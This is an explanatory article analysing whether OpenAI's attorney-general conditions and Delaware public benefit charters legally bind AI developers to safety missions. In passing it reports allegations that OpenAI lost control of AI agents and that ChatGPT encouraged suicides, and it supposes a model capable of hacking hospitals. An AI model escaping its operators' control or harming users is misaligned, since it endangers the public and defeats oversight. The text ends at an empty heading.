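# Public benefit corporation charters and attorney-general conditions as ways to enforce AI safety missions

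## Charities, public benefit corporations and the officials who supervise them

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have written a public mission into their founding legal documents. OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. A nonprofit controls the Delaware for-profit company that runs OpenAI's business. The company's certificate of incorporation (its binding founding document, also called a corporate charter) states that its public benefit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 the nonprofit accepted safety and governance conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the two states' chief legal officers, who in return did not oppose a restructuring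 of the business. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

State attorneys general do not usually have a say in how a technology company arranges its shares, but they did in OpenAI's case because it began as a charity.

### Who acts for a charity's beneficiaries

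A nonprofit corporation may earn money, but it has no shareholders to pay it to. Its certificate of incorporation states a purpose, and its directors must use its assets for that purpose. They owe fiduciary duties of loyalty, which means acting for the purpose and not for themselves or a third party, and care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide. In an ordinary company, these duties protect shareholders, who can sue directors who breach them. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too many or too loosely defined to sue, so a public official acts for them.

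In Delaware that official is the attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), described her as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a similar role under the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to the memorandum of understanding (MOU) that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with the OpenAI nonprofit on 27 October 2025, the Act gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, making sure that charities comply with their founding documents, and protecting their assets. The Act also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so both attorneys general supervise OpenAI,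 which is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California.

Exactly what these officials supervise is less settled. California's older cases mostly concern property diverted from a charity. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), the state accused a nonprofit of giving charitable assets to its own members for nothing. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations relied on that case in April 2025 when it petitioned Bonta to intervene at OpenAI, arguing that a charitable trust covered everything the nonprofit owned. OpenAI's lawyers replied in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the charitable assets were principally the nonprofit's ownership stakes in its own commercial arm, and that none of these had gone to private use. An official who protects a block of shares will mostly ask whether the charity got a fair price for it, while an official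 who protects the mission can ask how the business develops and tests its models.

Mat Marshall, a spokesman for Jennings, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) that state intervention at the level of the corporate charter "does not happen often" and usually concerns the business activities of nonprofit hospitals. California has a specific statute for such hospitals, and OpenAI's lawyers stressed that it applies only to health facilities. Bonta's office has left the separate matter of federal tax exemption to the Internal Revenue Service.

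### What a public benefit corporation is

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose shareholders can receive dividends and sell their shares. Unlike an ordinary company, it must name a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, and its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors may favour a public goal at some cost to sales or profits. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the form gives "a clear and durable vehicle" to companies whose goals go beyond shareholder gains. A PBC is much closer to an ordinary company than to a charity, because its profits can go to its owners and attorneys general are not its primary regulators, as they are for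 nonprofits. If a PBC with no nonprofit above it grossly disregarded its mission, only its shareholders would have recourse, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and by lawyers and advocates who campaigned against the original plan.

The term "public benefit corporation" can be confusing because in California a "nonprofit public benefit corporation" is a charity. The MOU uses both senses in consecutive paragraphs, first describing OpenAI's new company as a "for-profit public benefit corporation" and then listing "public benefit corporations" alongside charitable trusts as holders of the assets that the attorney general protects. The abbreviation PBC refers only to the for-profit kind.

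Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of OpenAI's closest rivals, is also a PBC. In May 2025, OpenAI called the PBC the standard for-profit structure for AGI laboratories "like Anthropic and X.ai" (OpenAI, 2025). Its lawyers described xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a Nevada PBC rather than a Delaware one. Those descriptions date from 2025 and may not match xAI's current legal form. Google and Meta develop their models inside conventional corporations, so a mission in the charter is far from universal among frontier developers.

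### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2025

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no products and relied on donations. According to OpenAI (2024), donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and technology companies also provided computing credits and discounts.

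That was not nearly enough, because the cost of computing rose with each generation of models and OpenAI estimated that building AGI would require raising on the order of $10 billion. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and a cap limited what investors and employees could earn, with any profit above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI clearly warned investors that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year. In a May 2025 letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain argued that they could enforce the company's adherence to its mission under this arrangement, because they supervised the charity that controlled the business.

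The hardest test of nonprofit control came in November 2023, when the board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. Virtually all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and he soon returned. OpenAI's lawyers say the nonprofit emerged stronger than ever, with five new independent directors within months and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen disagreed in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, arguing that the OpenAI enterprises had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, whatever the nonprofit's formal position.

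By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to raise so much money that, it said, investors would need conventional shares. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of a planned conversion. On 27 December OpenAI published its plan. A new PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hold some of its shares and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. Because the nonprofit would not have controlled the PBC, it could not have answered for what the PBC did, and the attorneys general could not have used their power over charities to supervise the company.

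Both offices objected, as did former employees and civic groups. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would still become a PBC. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The caps on profit would still be removed. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest under the old structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change in the near term. How much the reversal changed is debatable. The newsletter Obsolete concluded that the final plan largely gave OpenAI what it had wanted when it set out to sideline the nonprofit.

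The attorneys general continued to press OpenAI through the summer. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to its board that the company's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement. They interpreted their role broadly, treating the safety of a consumer product as something a supervisor of charities may demand.

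Bonta's office and the nonprofit signed the MOU on 27 October 2025. On 28 October Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection based on largely the same commitments, and OpenAI completed the restructuring that day. Bonta told Fortune that his office would not oppose it in court. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), the board's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation and the business had become OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission as the nonprofit.

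The Foundation held 26% of the PBC at closing, a stake worth about $130 billion, along with a warrant (a right to further shares) that pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Because the Foundation is a minority owner, its control depends on special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It also keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model. But according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was also to sit on the PBC's board, and a second director was due to leave that board within a year.

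Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the abandoned plan and the outcome point by point. These are the points that bear on enforcement:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Control at the level of management | None | Approval rights over safety and security decisions; sole power to appoint directors and a shared power to remove them |
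| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit | None | Over the nonprofit's use of its powers and over compliance with the conditions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% by press reports, plus all profit above the caps | About 9–19%, on a rumoured value of $30 billion | 26% plus the warrant; no claim to profit above a cap |

The group judged the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Both judgments can be right because they use different baselines. The attorneys general gained a great deal compared with the abandoned plan. Compared with OpenAI's earlier structure, however, they gave up general authority over a charity that ran the business in exchange for narrower authority over a charity that shares in running it, plus a list of specific promises.

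### What the dispute turns on

A charter can require directors to pursue the mission or merely allow them to, and OpenAI has described its own position in two ways. It says on its website that the PBC "is required to advance its stated mission", but its lawyers wrote to Bonta in May 2025 that directors must balance the mission against two other sets of interests. Directors could satisfy a duty to balance with a decision that sets the mission back, as long as they had weighed the mission. On safety and security issues, the PBC's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, so whether they have a legal duty to pursue it may depend on the kind of decision. The stricter rule covers decisions about releasing a dangerous model but probably not lobbying against a safety law, a gap that Not For Private Gain regretted.

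A court will hear a claim that a PBC has neglected its mission only from someone with standing, the legal right to bring that claim. Shareholders of a PBC may have standing, but most of them invested to make money. The Foundation has ample power over the PBC, but nearly the same people direct both. The attorneys general can act on their older authority over the nonprofit and on the conditions, which in California's case include an agreed court for disputes. Neither power clearly lets them sue the PBC's directors for neglecting its public benefit. Members of the public, whom the mission is meant to benefit, have the weakest position.

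The conditions require OpenAI to meet with the attorneys general and keep them informed, but much of what the attorneys general learn comes from the company they are supervising. Bonta's office agreed not to object on the condition that the information OpenAI had supplied was accurate. A year later, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about incidents in which the company had lost control of its AI agents. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a reply from OpenAI's spokesman that the company had engaged constructively with the office. When a company and its supervisor disagree about what the company has disclosed, an employee may be the only independent source. Whistleblower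 laws typically protect people who report a violation of law, so whether an employee who reports a breach is protected depends in part on whether breaking a charter or a promise to an attorney general counts as a violation.

Commentators tend towards one of three views. Some hold that the attorneys general's conditions bind OpenAI, because its nonprofit gave specific undertakings to officials who already had legal authority over it and can take it to court if it breaks them. Others hold that the duty comes from the public benefit charter, which obliges directors to weigh the mission whether or not an attorney general is supervising them. That duty would also apply to Anthropic. Sceptics hold that neither constrains OpenAI, because almost the same people sit on both of its boards, its shareholders want a return, and the attorneys general had their best chance to stop the restructuring in 2025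 and let it through.

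## The case that the attorney-general conditions are binding

Both attorneys general have described the conditions as promises that they can enforce. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta called them "concessions" that his office had secured through extensive negotiations. Jennings told the Financial Times within days of the closing that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" for the public. Not For Private Gain agreed that the conditions have legal force, writing that OpenAI could not disregard or dilute them without risking legal action. Its reservations were that some of the promises are vague and others depend on documents that OpenAI has not published.

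The argument rests partly on contract law, because OpenAI's nonprofit signed an agreement in California and got something in return. It also rests on charity law, which gave both attorneys general power over the nonprofit before it promised them anything. Even if a court would struggle to enforce a promise as a contract, the promise can still count under charity law as evidence of what the nonprofit's directors accepted that the mission required of them.

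### The commitments in California's MOU

The MOU between the California Department of Justice (2025) and the nonprofit has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first 21 contain the commitments and the last seven contain the legal terms.

Paragraphs 5 and 6 mostly repeat existing law. The nonprofit's directors "shall" act to further the mission, with loyalty and care, and the board must cause the nonprofit to carry out the charitable purpose in its certificate of incorporation. Repeating these duties was still useful to Bonta. In its May 2025 letter to him, OpenAI (2025) had set aside arguments about the scope of his authority, the choice between California and Delaware law, and the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations between a corporation and its directors. OpenAI could have raised any of these later. By signing the MOU, the nonprofit agreed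 that it holds charitable assets in California and accepted a recital naming it as an example of the out-of-state nonprofits covered by California's charity statute. Delaware law still governs the directors' fiduciary duties, so a California judge would have to apply it to that part of a dispute.

Paragraph 8 concerns the mission-only clause, the stricter rule in the PBC's certificate for safety and security issues. The clause forbids the board to consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The paragraph cites section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, which allows a certificate to change the board's ordinary power to manage the company. The clause covers everything members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role, as well as the PBC board's own decisions on safety and security. It binds the PBC's directors because it is in their company's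 certificate. In the MOU, the nonprofit also promises the state that the clause exists, which gives the attorney general a complaint of his own if the clause is removed.

The PBC could not remove the mission-only clause without the nonprofit's written approval, because the clause is in Article III of the certificate and paragraph 7 requires that approval for any amendment to the article. But the state might not hear about the change beforehand. Paragraph 19 entitles the attorney general to notice of a change to the PBC's mission, and the PBC could arguably remove the clause without changing the wording of the mission.

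Paragraphs 9 to 11, which set out the SSC's place and powers, are the most important part of the MOU for the safety of OpenAI's models. Under paragraph 9, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and keeps the authority that the nonprofit's board gave it in a written consent of 15 September 2024, including oversight of how OpenAI develops and deploys models. The PBC and the nonprofit must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and must promptly send the attorney general that contract and any material amendment. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, a standard that means little to anyone who doesn't know what that practice was. Not For Private Gain complained that the committee's powers were either loosely defined or set out in non-public documents. Bonta's office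 is entitled to the contract, so it is better able than the public to assess those powers.

The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's (paragraph 10). He may observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get about AI safety and security. The committee would have trouble using its approval right if it had to rely on the PBC's management to decide what to tell it.

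Under paragraph 11 the committee can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets such thresholds itself, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Without paragraph 11, the company could have argued that a model within its own thresholds was cleared for release and that the committee had no say. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. However, paragraph 11 does not require the committee to use that authority, even to stop a dangerous model. Not For Private Gain relied on charity law to fill this gap. The committee's members are directors of the nonprofit and owe a duty to its mission, so in principle an attorney general can intervene if they approve a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

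Under paragraph 12, OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. The words "and others" extend the commitment to everyone, but the paragraph sets no standard for how much mitigation is enough, and "continue" suggests that the measures OpenAI was taking in October 2025 would satisfy it.

The reporting terms are easier to apply. Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission, which Delaware law does not require of a PBC. Paragraph 18 requires members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter, or more often as needed. OpenAI must also give the office "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission".

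Paragraph 19 deals with changes to the structure itself. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the mission in the PBC's certificate
- an amendment that takes away its sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, or materially reduces the rights of its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

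Under paragraph 20, the notice must include every material fact. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not start. The attorney general may hire experts to review the proposal, and the nonprofit pays their reasonable costs. He cannot veto a transaction, but the notice period gives him time to ask a court to stop it before it closes, which is much easier than asking a court to undo it afterwards. Paragraph 20 covers only these reviews, so Bonta could not use it to bill the nonprofit for experts investigating how OpenAI tests its models.

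### Delaware's version

Jennings set out her conditions in the Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain matched it to the MOU paragraph by paragraph, and most of the commitments appear in both documents. The table adds details from the summary that the Delaware Department of Justice published the same day.

| Commitment | California's MOU | Delaware's Statement of No Objection |
|---|---|---|
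| OpenAI Charter | Paragraph 4: the PBC will "publish" it | Paragraph 3: the PBC uses its principles to carry out the mission |
| Mission-only clause | Paragraph 8: binds "the PBC Board" | Paragraph 6: binds "the PBC directors", otherwise the same |
| SSC's approval right and power to halt releases | Paragraphs 9 and 11 | Paragraphs 7 and 9 |
| SSC chair outside the PBC's board | Paragraph 10 | Paragraph 8 |
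| Risks to teens and others | Paragraph 12 | Absent from the published summary |
| Second director outside the PBC's board within a year | Paragraph 14: "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair | Paragraph 12: at least two directors, counting the chair |
| Annual public reports | Paragraph 17 | Paragraph 15 |
| Regular meetings | Paragraph 18 | Paragraph 16 |
| 21 days' notice of certain changes | Paragraph 19 | Paragraph 17 |
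| Experts at the nonprofit's expense | Paragraph 20 | Paragraph 18 |
| Headquarters in California | Paragraph 1 | Absent from the published summary |

The most significant difference concerns the OpenAI Charter. The operative verb in California's paragraph 4 is "publish", so read literally, it only requires the PBC to keep the Charter on its website. The paragraph also describes the Charter as containing the principles that "the PBC will use to execute the Mission", which supports a stronger reading. Delaware's summary describes the PBC as using those principles. An attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

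OpenAI's Charter pledges that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Not For Private Gain coalition welcomed the renewed commitment but thought it would legally bind the PBC only if the company put it in its certificate of incorporation. The company has not done so, and by the coalition's reasoning at least one promise in the conditions therefore does not legally bind the PBC. An attorney general could still cite that promise against the nonprofit, whose directors appoint the PBC's board.

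The wording about the second independent director could also matter. Delaware's version specifies only the number of directors, so the nonprofit could comply by recruiting someone new. California's refers to a "current" director who will serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave one. In the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), critics of the restructuring accepted that recruiting Paul Christiano as a new director had satisfied the requirement. They called the compliance minimal, but treated the MOU's terms throughout as OpenAI's legal responsibilities.

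The two documents also differ in form. Delaware's is a statement of the attorney general's decision, and Jennings obtained the commitments "as a condition" of issuing it. *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (Delaware Governor's Office, 2025) calls the outcome both a "settlement" and an "agreement". Neither label determines how a court would treat it. If OpenAI broke a Delaware condition, Jennings would more naturally withdraw her non-objection and use her existing authority over the nonprofit than sue for breach of contract, which would be a less certain route. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that her department served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI a year after approving the restructuring.

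### Whether the MOU is a contract

Courts decide whether a document is binding by what the parties agreed, even if its title is "memorandum of understanding", which people often use for non-binding documents. The commitments in this MOU follow the words "It is therefore agreed". In paragraph 26, the signatories confirm that they have authority to bind their parties to "the terms of this Agreement". Under paragraph 24, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes arising under the MOU, and both parties consent to its jurisdiction. Paragraph 27 allows termination only with the written consent of both parties. The parties would have had little reason to choose a court or restrict termination if they had meant only to state their intentions.

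A contract in California also needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something of value for the other's promise. The attorney general promised OpenAI in paragraph 22 of the MOU that he "shall not object to the Recapitalization", the MOU's term for the restructuring. A promise not to bring a plausible legal challenge normally counts as consideration, and this one was very valuable to OpenAI because its investors had made their money conditional on the restructuring.

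OpenAI could reply that a promise to obey existing law gives the other side nothing new, which is probably true of paragraphs 5 and 6. But other terms go beyond existing law, including the public reports and the requirement that a majority of the PBC's directors be independent, and these are enough to support an agreement. OpenAI could also point to paragraph 28, where the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", and argue that he gave nothing in exchange for its promises. The better reading is that the specific promise in paragraph 22 takes precedence over the general reservation, which preserves his other rights. Paragraph 23 supports this reading, because it limits the MOU's effect to this transaction and leaves each party's rights in other litigation intact.

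Even if a court found a defect in the bargain, the attorney general could still invoke promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise on which someone else reasonably relied. Paragraph 28 records that he was "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and Representations, which OpenAI had asserted to be true and accurate in all material respects. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it had not expected him to rely on them.

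It is harder to tell whether the conditions still bind OpenAI now that the restructuring has closed, but most of the MOU's text suggests that they do. The argument against is that paragraph 22 concerns an objection to one transaction, the time for objecting has passed, and OpenAI met the conditions by setting up the promised structure. However, the annual reports, quarterly meetings, notice periods and one-year deadline for a second independent director could only apply after closing, and the MOU has no expiry date. The parties also wrote in exceptions where they wanted flexibility. Paragraph 1 makes the commitment to keep the headquarters in California subject to the directors' fiduciary duties, and under paragraph 2 the nonprofit's control lasts only as long as it chooses to keep its Class N shares. Most of the safety terms have no such qualification.

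### The missing party, the "Representations" and the missing penalty

The PBC did not sign the MOU. The parties are the attorney general, on behalf of the People of California, and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. Renny Hwang, deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, signed for the nonprofit. The agreement defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit and its subsidiaries, but defines "the Parties" more narrowly. A contract ordinarily binds only its parties, yet many of the promises concern what "the PBC will" do.

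This weakens the attorney general's position but does not defeat it. The nonprofit promised that the PBC would publish reports, so if no report appears, the nonprofit has broken its promise, even if the PBC was supposed to write the report. The nonprofit has the means to keep that promise because it appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. The MOU also requires two contracts between the nonprofit and the PBC. One gives the SSC its approval right, and the other, under paragraph 13, obliges the PBC to provide the nonprofit with research, technology and staff that it reasonably needs. Because the PBC is bound by contract to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit to the state, the attorney general could demand that the nonprofit enforce its rights if the PBC ignored the committee. However, nearly the same directors would be on both sides of that dispute.

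Another weakness is that the commitments appear under the heading "Representations." To lawyers, a representation is a statement of fact that the other side relies on, while a covenant is a promise about future conduct. Breaking a covenant breaches the contract, but a party whose representation was true when made may not be in breach if it later becomes false. If every commitment were only a representation, OpenAI could argue that it had accurately described its structure in October 2025 and promised nothing about the future.

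The wording of the paragraphs makes that argument difficult. The reporting, meeting and notice terms use "will", and under paragraph 11 the SSC "has and will continue to have" its authority. A recital also records the attorney general's understanding that the Representations "will be implemented". A court would probably treat the forward-looking paragraphs as promises, whatever the heading above them. The risk that it would not is greater for paragraph 8, which is in the present tense (the certificate "contains" the mission-only clause). The attorney general would have to argue that this statement about the certificate on closing day implied that the clause would stay there.

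The MOU also states no penalty, such as a set sum for a missed report or a late notice. No breach automatically transfers shares or voting power, or revives the attorney general's right to object. No court approved the MOU as part of a judgment. When a state settles a lawsuit, it can ask the judge to enter the terms as an order, and anyone who disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt. Under the MOU, the attorney general would have to sue, prove a breach and obtain an order before contempt became available.

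### What a court could order for breach of contract

When a contract states no penalty, the general law supplies the remedies. The usual one is damages, which compensate the injured party for its loss. Damages would be of little use here because, if OpenAI failed to publish a report or cancelled a quarterly meeting, the injury to the People of California would be real but hard to value in money. The main exception is paragraph 20, because if OpenAI refused to reimburse the cost of the attorney general's experts, he could sue to recover it.

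Specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires, would be far more useful. Courts grant it when money is an inadequate substitute, as it clearly is for information about the safety of AI models, and when the terms are precise enough to show exactly what the defendant must do. A judge could readily order the nonprofit to hand over its contract with the PBC, attend a meeting or serve a notice, and could block a change of control until the 21 days had run. Ordering OpenAI to mitigate risks to teens would be harder, because paragraph 12 gives no measure of success. A court could order the PBC to produce its annual report but would hesitate to decide how well the report "demonstrates" progress.

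California's Civil Code does not allow specific performance of an agreement to procure the act of a third person. Because the PBC is not a party to the contract, OpenAI could argue that the PBC is a third person and that no judge could order the nonprofit to make it publish anything. The attorney general could avoid this problem by asking for an order about the nonprofit's own conduct, such as using its approval right, enforcing its contracts with the PBC or replacing directors who refuse to cooperate.

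The attorney general might instead seek rescission, which cancels a contract that someone agreed to because of fraud or a serious mistake. Under paragraph 22, his promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material fact and no material change has made its information out of date. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence emerging in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. If that evidence showed that OpenAI had withheld a material fact, Bonta could say that his promise no longer held.

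Rescission would release both sides, though. The attorney general would lose the reports, the notices and the SSC commitments, and regain the right to object to a restructuring that OpenAI has already completed. Courts are reluctant to undo transactions at the expense of innocent parties, and outside investors now hold shares in the restructured company. If he discovered a false statement, he would probably do better to keep the MOU in force and sue on it.

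### What California's charity statute adds

California's charity statute, the Supervision Act (Government Code section 12580 and following), would apply to the nonprofit even without the MOU. Under section 12588, the attorney general can investigate a charity's transactions and relationships to find out whether it is carrying out its purposes. He can also order people and companies outside the charity to produce documents and give information under oath, so he could question the PBC about the nonprofit even though the PBC is not a party to the MOU.

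Section 12591 lets the attorney general go to court to secure compliance. Section 12598 confirms that he also has broad powers under the common law of charities. Under that law, courts can order a charity to stop misusing its assets, require an account of how it has used them, recover what it has diverted and make directors compensate it for losses they caused. They can also remove people who run a charity in breach of their duties. With a Delaware nonprofit, a request to remove directors would raise the internal affairs doctrine again, and OpenAI would probably argue that only a Delaware court should decide who sits on its board.

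If the attorney general wins an enforcement action, he can recover his legal fees and the cost of his investigators and experts, which makes up for the narrow wording of paragraph 20. He has ten years to sue on some claims, including those to enforce a charitable trust. Court orders and personal liability for directors are more serious threats than the Act's civil penalties. Even a violation committed with intent to deceive carries a penalty of no more than $10,000, which is trivial for the OpenAI Foundation.

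Under the Act, the attorney general would normally have to prove disloyalty or serious carelessness to show that the nonprofit's directors betrayed its mission, because courts give considerable latitude to directors who make an informed decision in good faith. A judge might therefore defer to them on whether OpenAI should have delayed a particular model. Under the MOU, the attorney general would not need to prove a bad motive. If the nonprofit consented to a change of control without giving 21 days' notice, it would break its promise even if its directors sincerely believed that the sale served humanity. Not For Private Gain similarly argued that the attorneys general can now enforce specific terms as well as general fiduciary duties, and that regular meetings should make their oversight more active.

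The MOU can also strengthen a case under the Act. Directors who agreed in writing that safety decisions must ignore shareholders' interests would struggle to argue in court that weighing those interests was a reasonable way to pursue the mission. Records of the SSC's decisions, made at the time, would make such a case easier to prove. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to demand these records for major releases, but the MOU does not expressly require them.

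When Bonta sued in November 2026, the caption of the California Department of Justice's complaint cited the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the public nuisance statute, but neither the MOU nor the Supervision Act. Unlike the MOU, the UCL applies directly to the PBC, which is a defendant alongside the Foundation, and carries a penalty. This is a simpler explanation for the choice than that his office doubts the strength of its own agreement. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, plus injunctions and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. The MOU's reservation of rights left Bonta free to choose these claims, and nothing in it prevents him from suing on the MOU as well. The complaint already alleges that OpenAI withheld information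 from his office, which is close to the subject of paragraph 18.

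## The case that a public benefit charter is itself a duty

Anthropic has no agreement with an attorney general like the one OpenAI's nonprofit signed, so any binding duty to pursue its safety mission must come from Delaware's corporation statute and its certificate of incorporation. The same statute governs OpenAI Group PBC, and would still govern it if both attorneys general dropped their conditions.

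### What the statute requires of directors

Delaware's special rules for PBCs are eight short sections of its General Corporation Law, collected in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under section 362, a PBC "shall be managed in a manner that balances" profit, the stated benefit and the interests of the people affected. Section 365(a) puts the same duty on the board. Neither section contains an exception for companies whose certificates provide otherwise.

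The duty departs from ordinary company law. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes shareholder value as the ultimate purpose of decisions in a traditional Delaware corporation. Directors of such a company can spend money on safety, but they must be able to defend the spending as good for shareholders in the end, whereas directors of a PBC can defend it as good for the public.

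Suppose Anthropic's directors had to decide whether to release a model that was very good at writing software and also at breaking into hospital networks. Section 365(a) would require them to consider the effect on hospitals and whether the release was consistent with the purpose in the company's certificate, as well as the expected revenue. But the statute does not specify how much weight each factor should get, so a board that had considered them all could still lawfully release the model.

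The wording of the certificate determines what the directors must weigh. Section 362(b) defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect on people or interests other than the shareholders as such, or a reduction of negative effects. A safety mission clearly qualifies. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A critic could hold the board to the word "responsibly", but "long-term benefit of humanity" could support either releasing a useful model early or holding it back for another year of tests.

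Section 366 requires the company to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include:

- the objectives that the board has set
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress
- factual information, based on those standards, about the company's success
- an assessment of that success.

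This requirement is the closest the statute comes to making a board say what its mission means in practice. If a board adopted a standard for testing models and then reported missing it, shareholders would have useful evidence. However, the board chooses the standards, and the statute does not require the company to publish the results or have an outsider check them. A certificate can require more, including annual statements, publication and third-party certification. The MOU filled part of this gap for OpenAI by requiring annual public reports. Anthropic's statements will be easier to obtain once its shares trade publicly, because anyone can then become a shareholder.

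### Why directors rarely face liability

Under section 365(b), directors do not owe people a duty just because they have an interest in the stated benefit or are affected by the company's conduct, so members of the public have no claim of their own. A hospital that lost its patient records to an attack by a Claude model could not sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the long-term benefit of humanity, although it might have a claim against the company under other laws. Supporters of public benefit corporations can fairly answer that the subsection only limits who can sue. Directors still owe the duty in section 365(a) to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

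Those shareholders must also overcome a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions. The law treats directors as having fulfilled their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if the decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A shareholder who objects to the substance of a decision therefore has to show that no sensible person would have approved it. That will seldom be possible for decisions about frontier models, because experts disagree about how dangerous the models are.

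Section 365(c) makes it easier for directors to count as disinterested. Owning shares in a PBC does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A director whose own shares would rise in value on the release of a model can therefore vote for the release and keep the protection given to disinterested directors. Start-ups usually pay people partly in shares, so the rule is hard to avoid, but it is generous when profit and public safety conflict.

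The same subsection also limits directors' liability for damages. Delaware lets a company's certificate free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith if the directors had no conflict of interest. If a PBC's certificate includes the usual protection, directors without a conflict would pay no damages for ignoring the mission, and a shareholder would mostly have to seek a court order. The certificate can reverse this rule, so founders can choose to expose directors to damages for neglecting the mission.

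### The first ruling on the balancing duty

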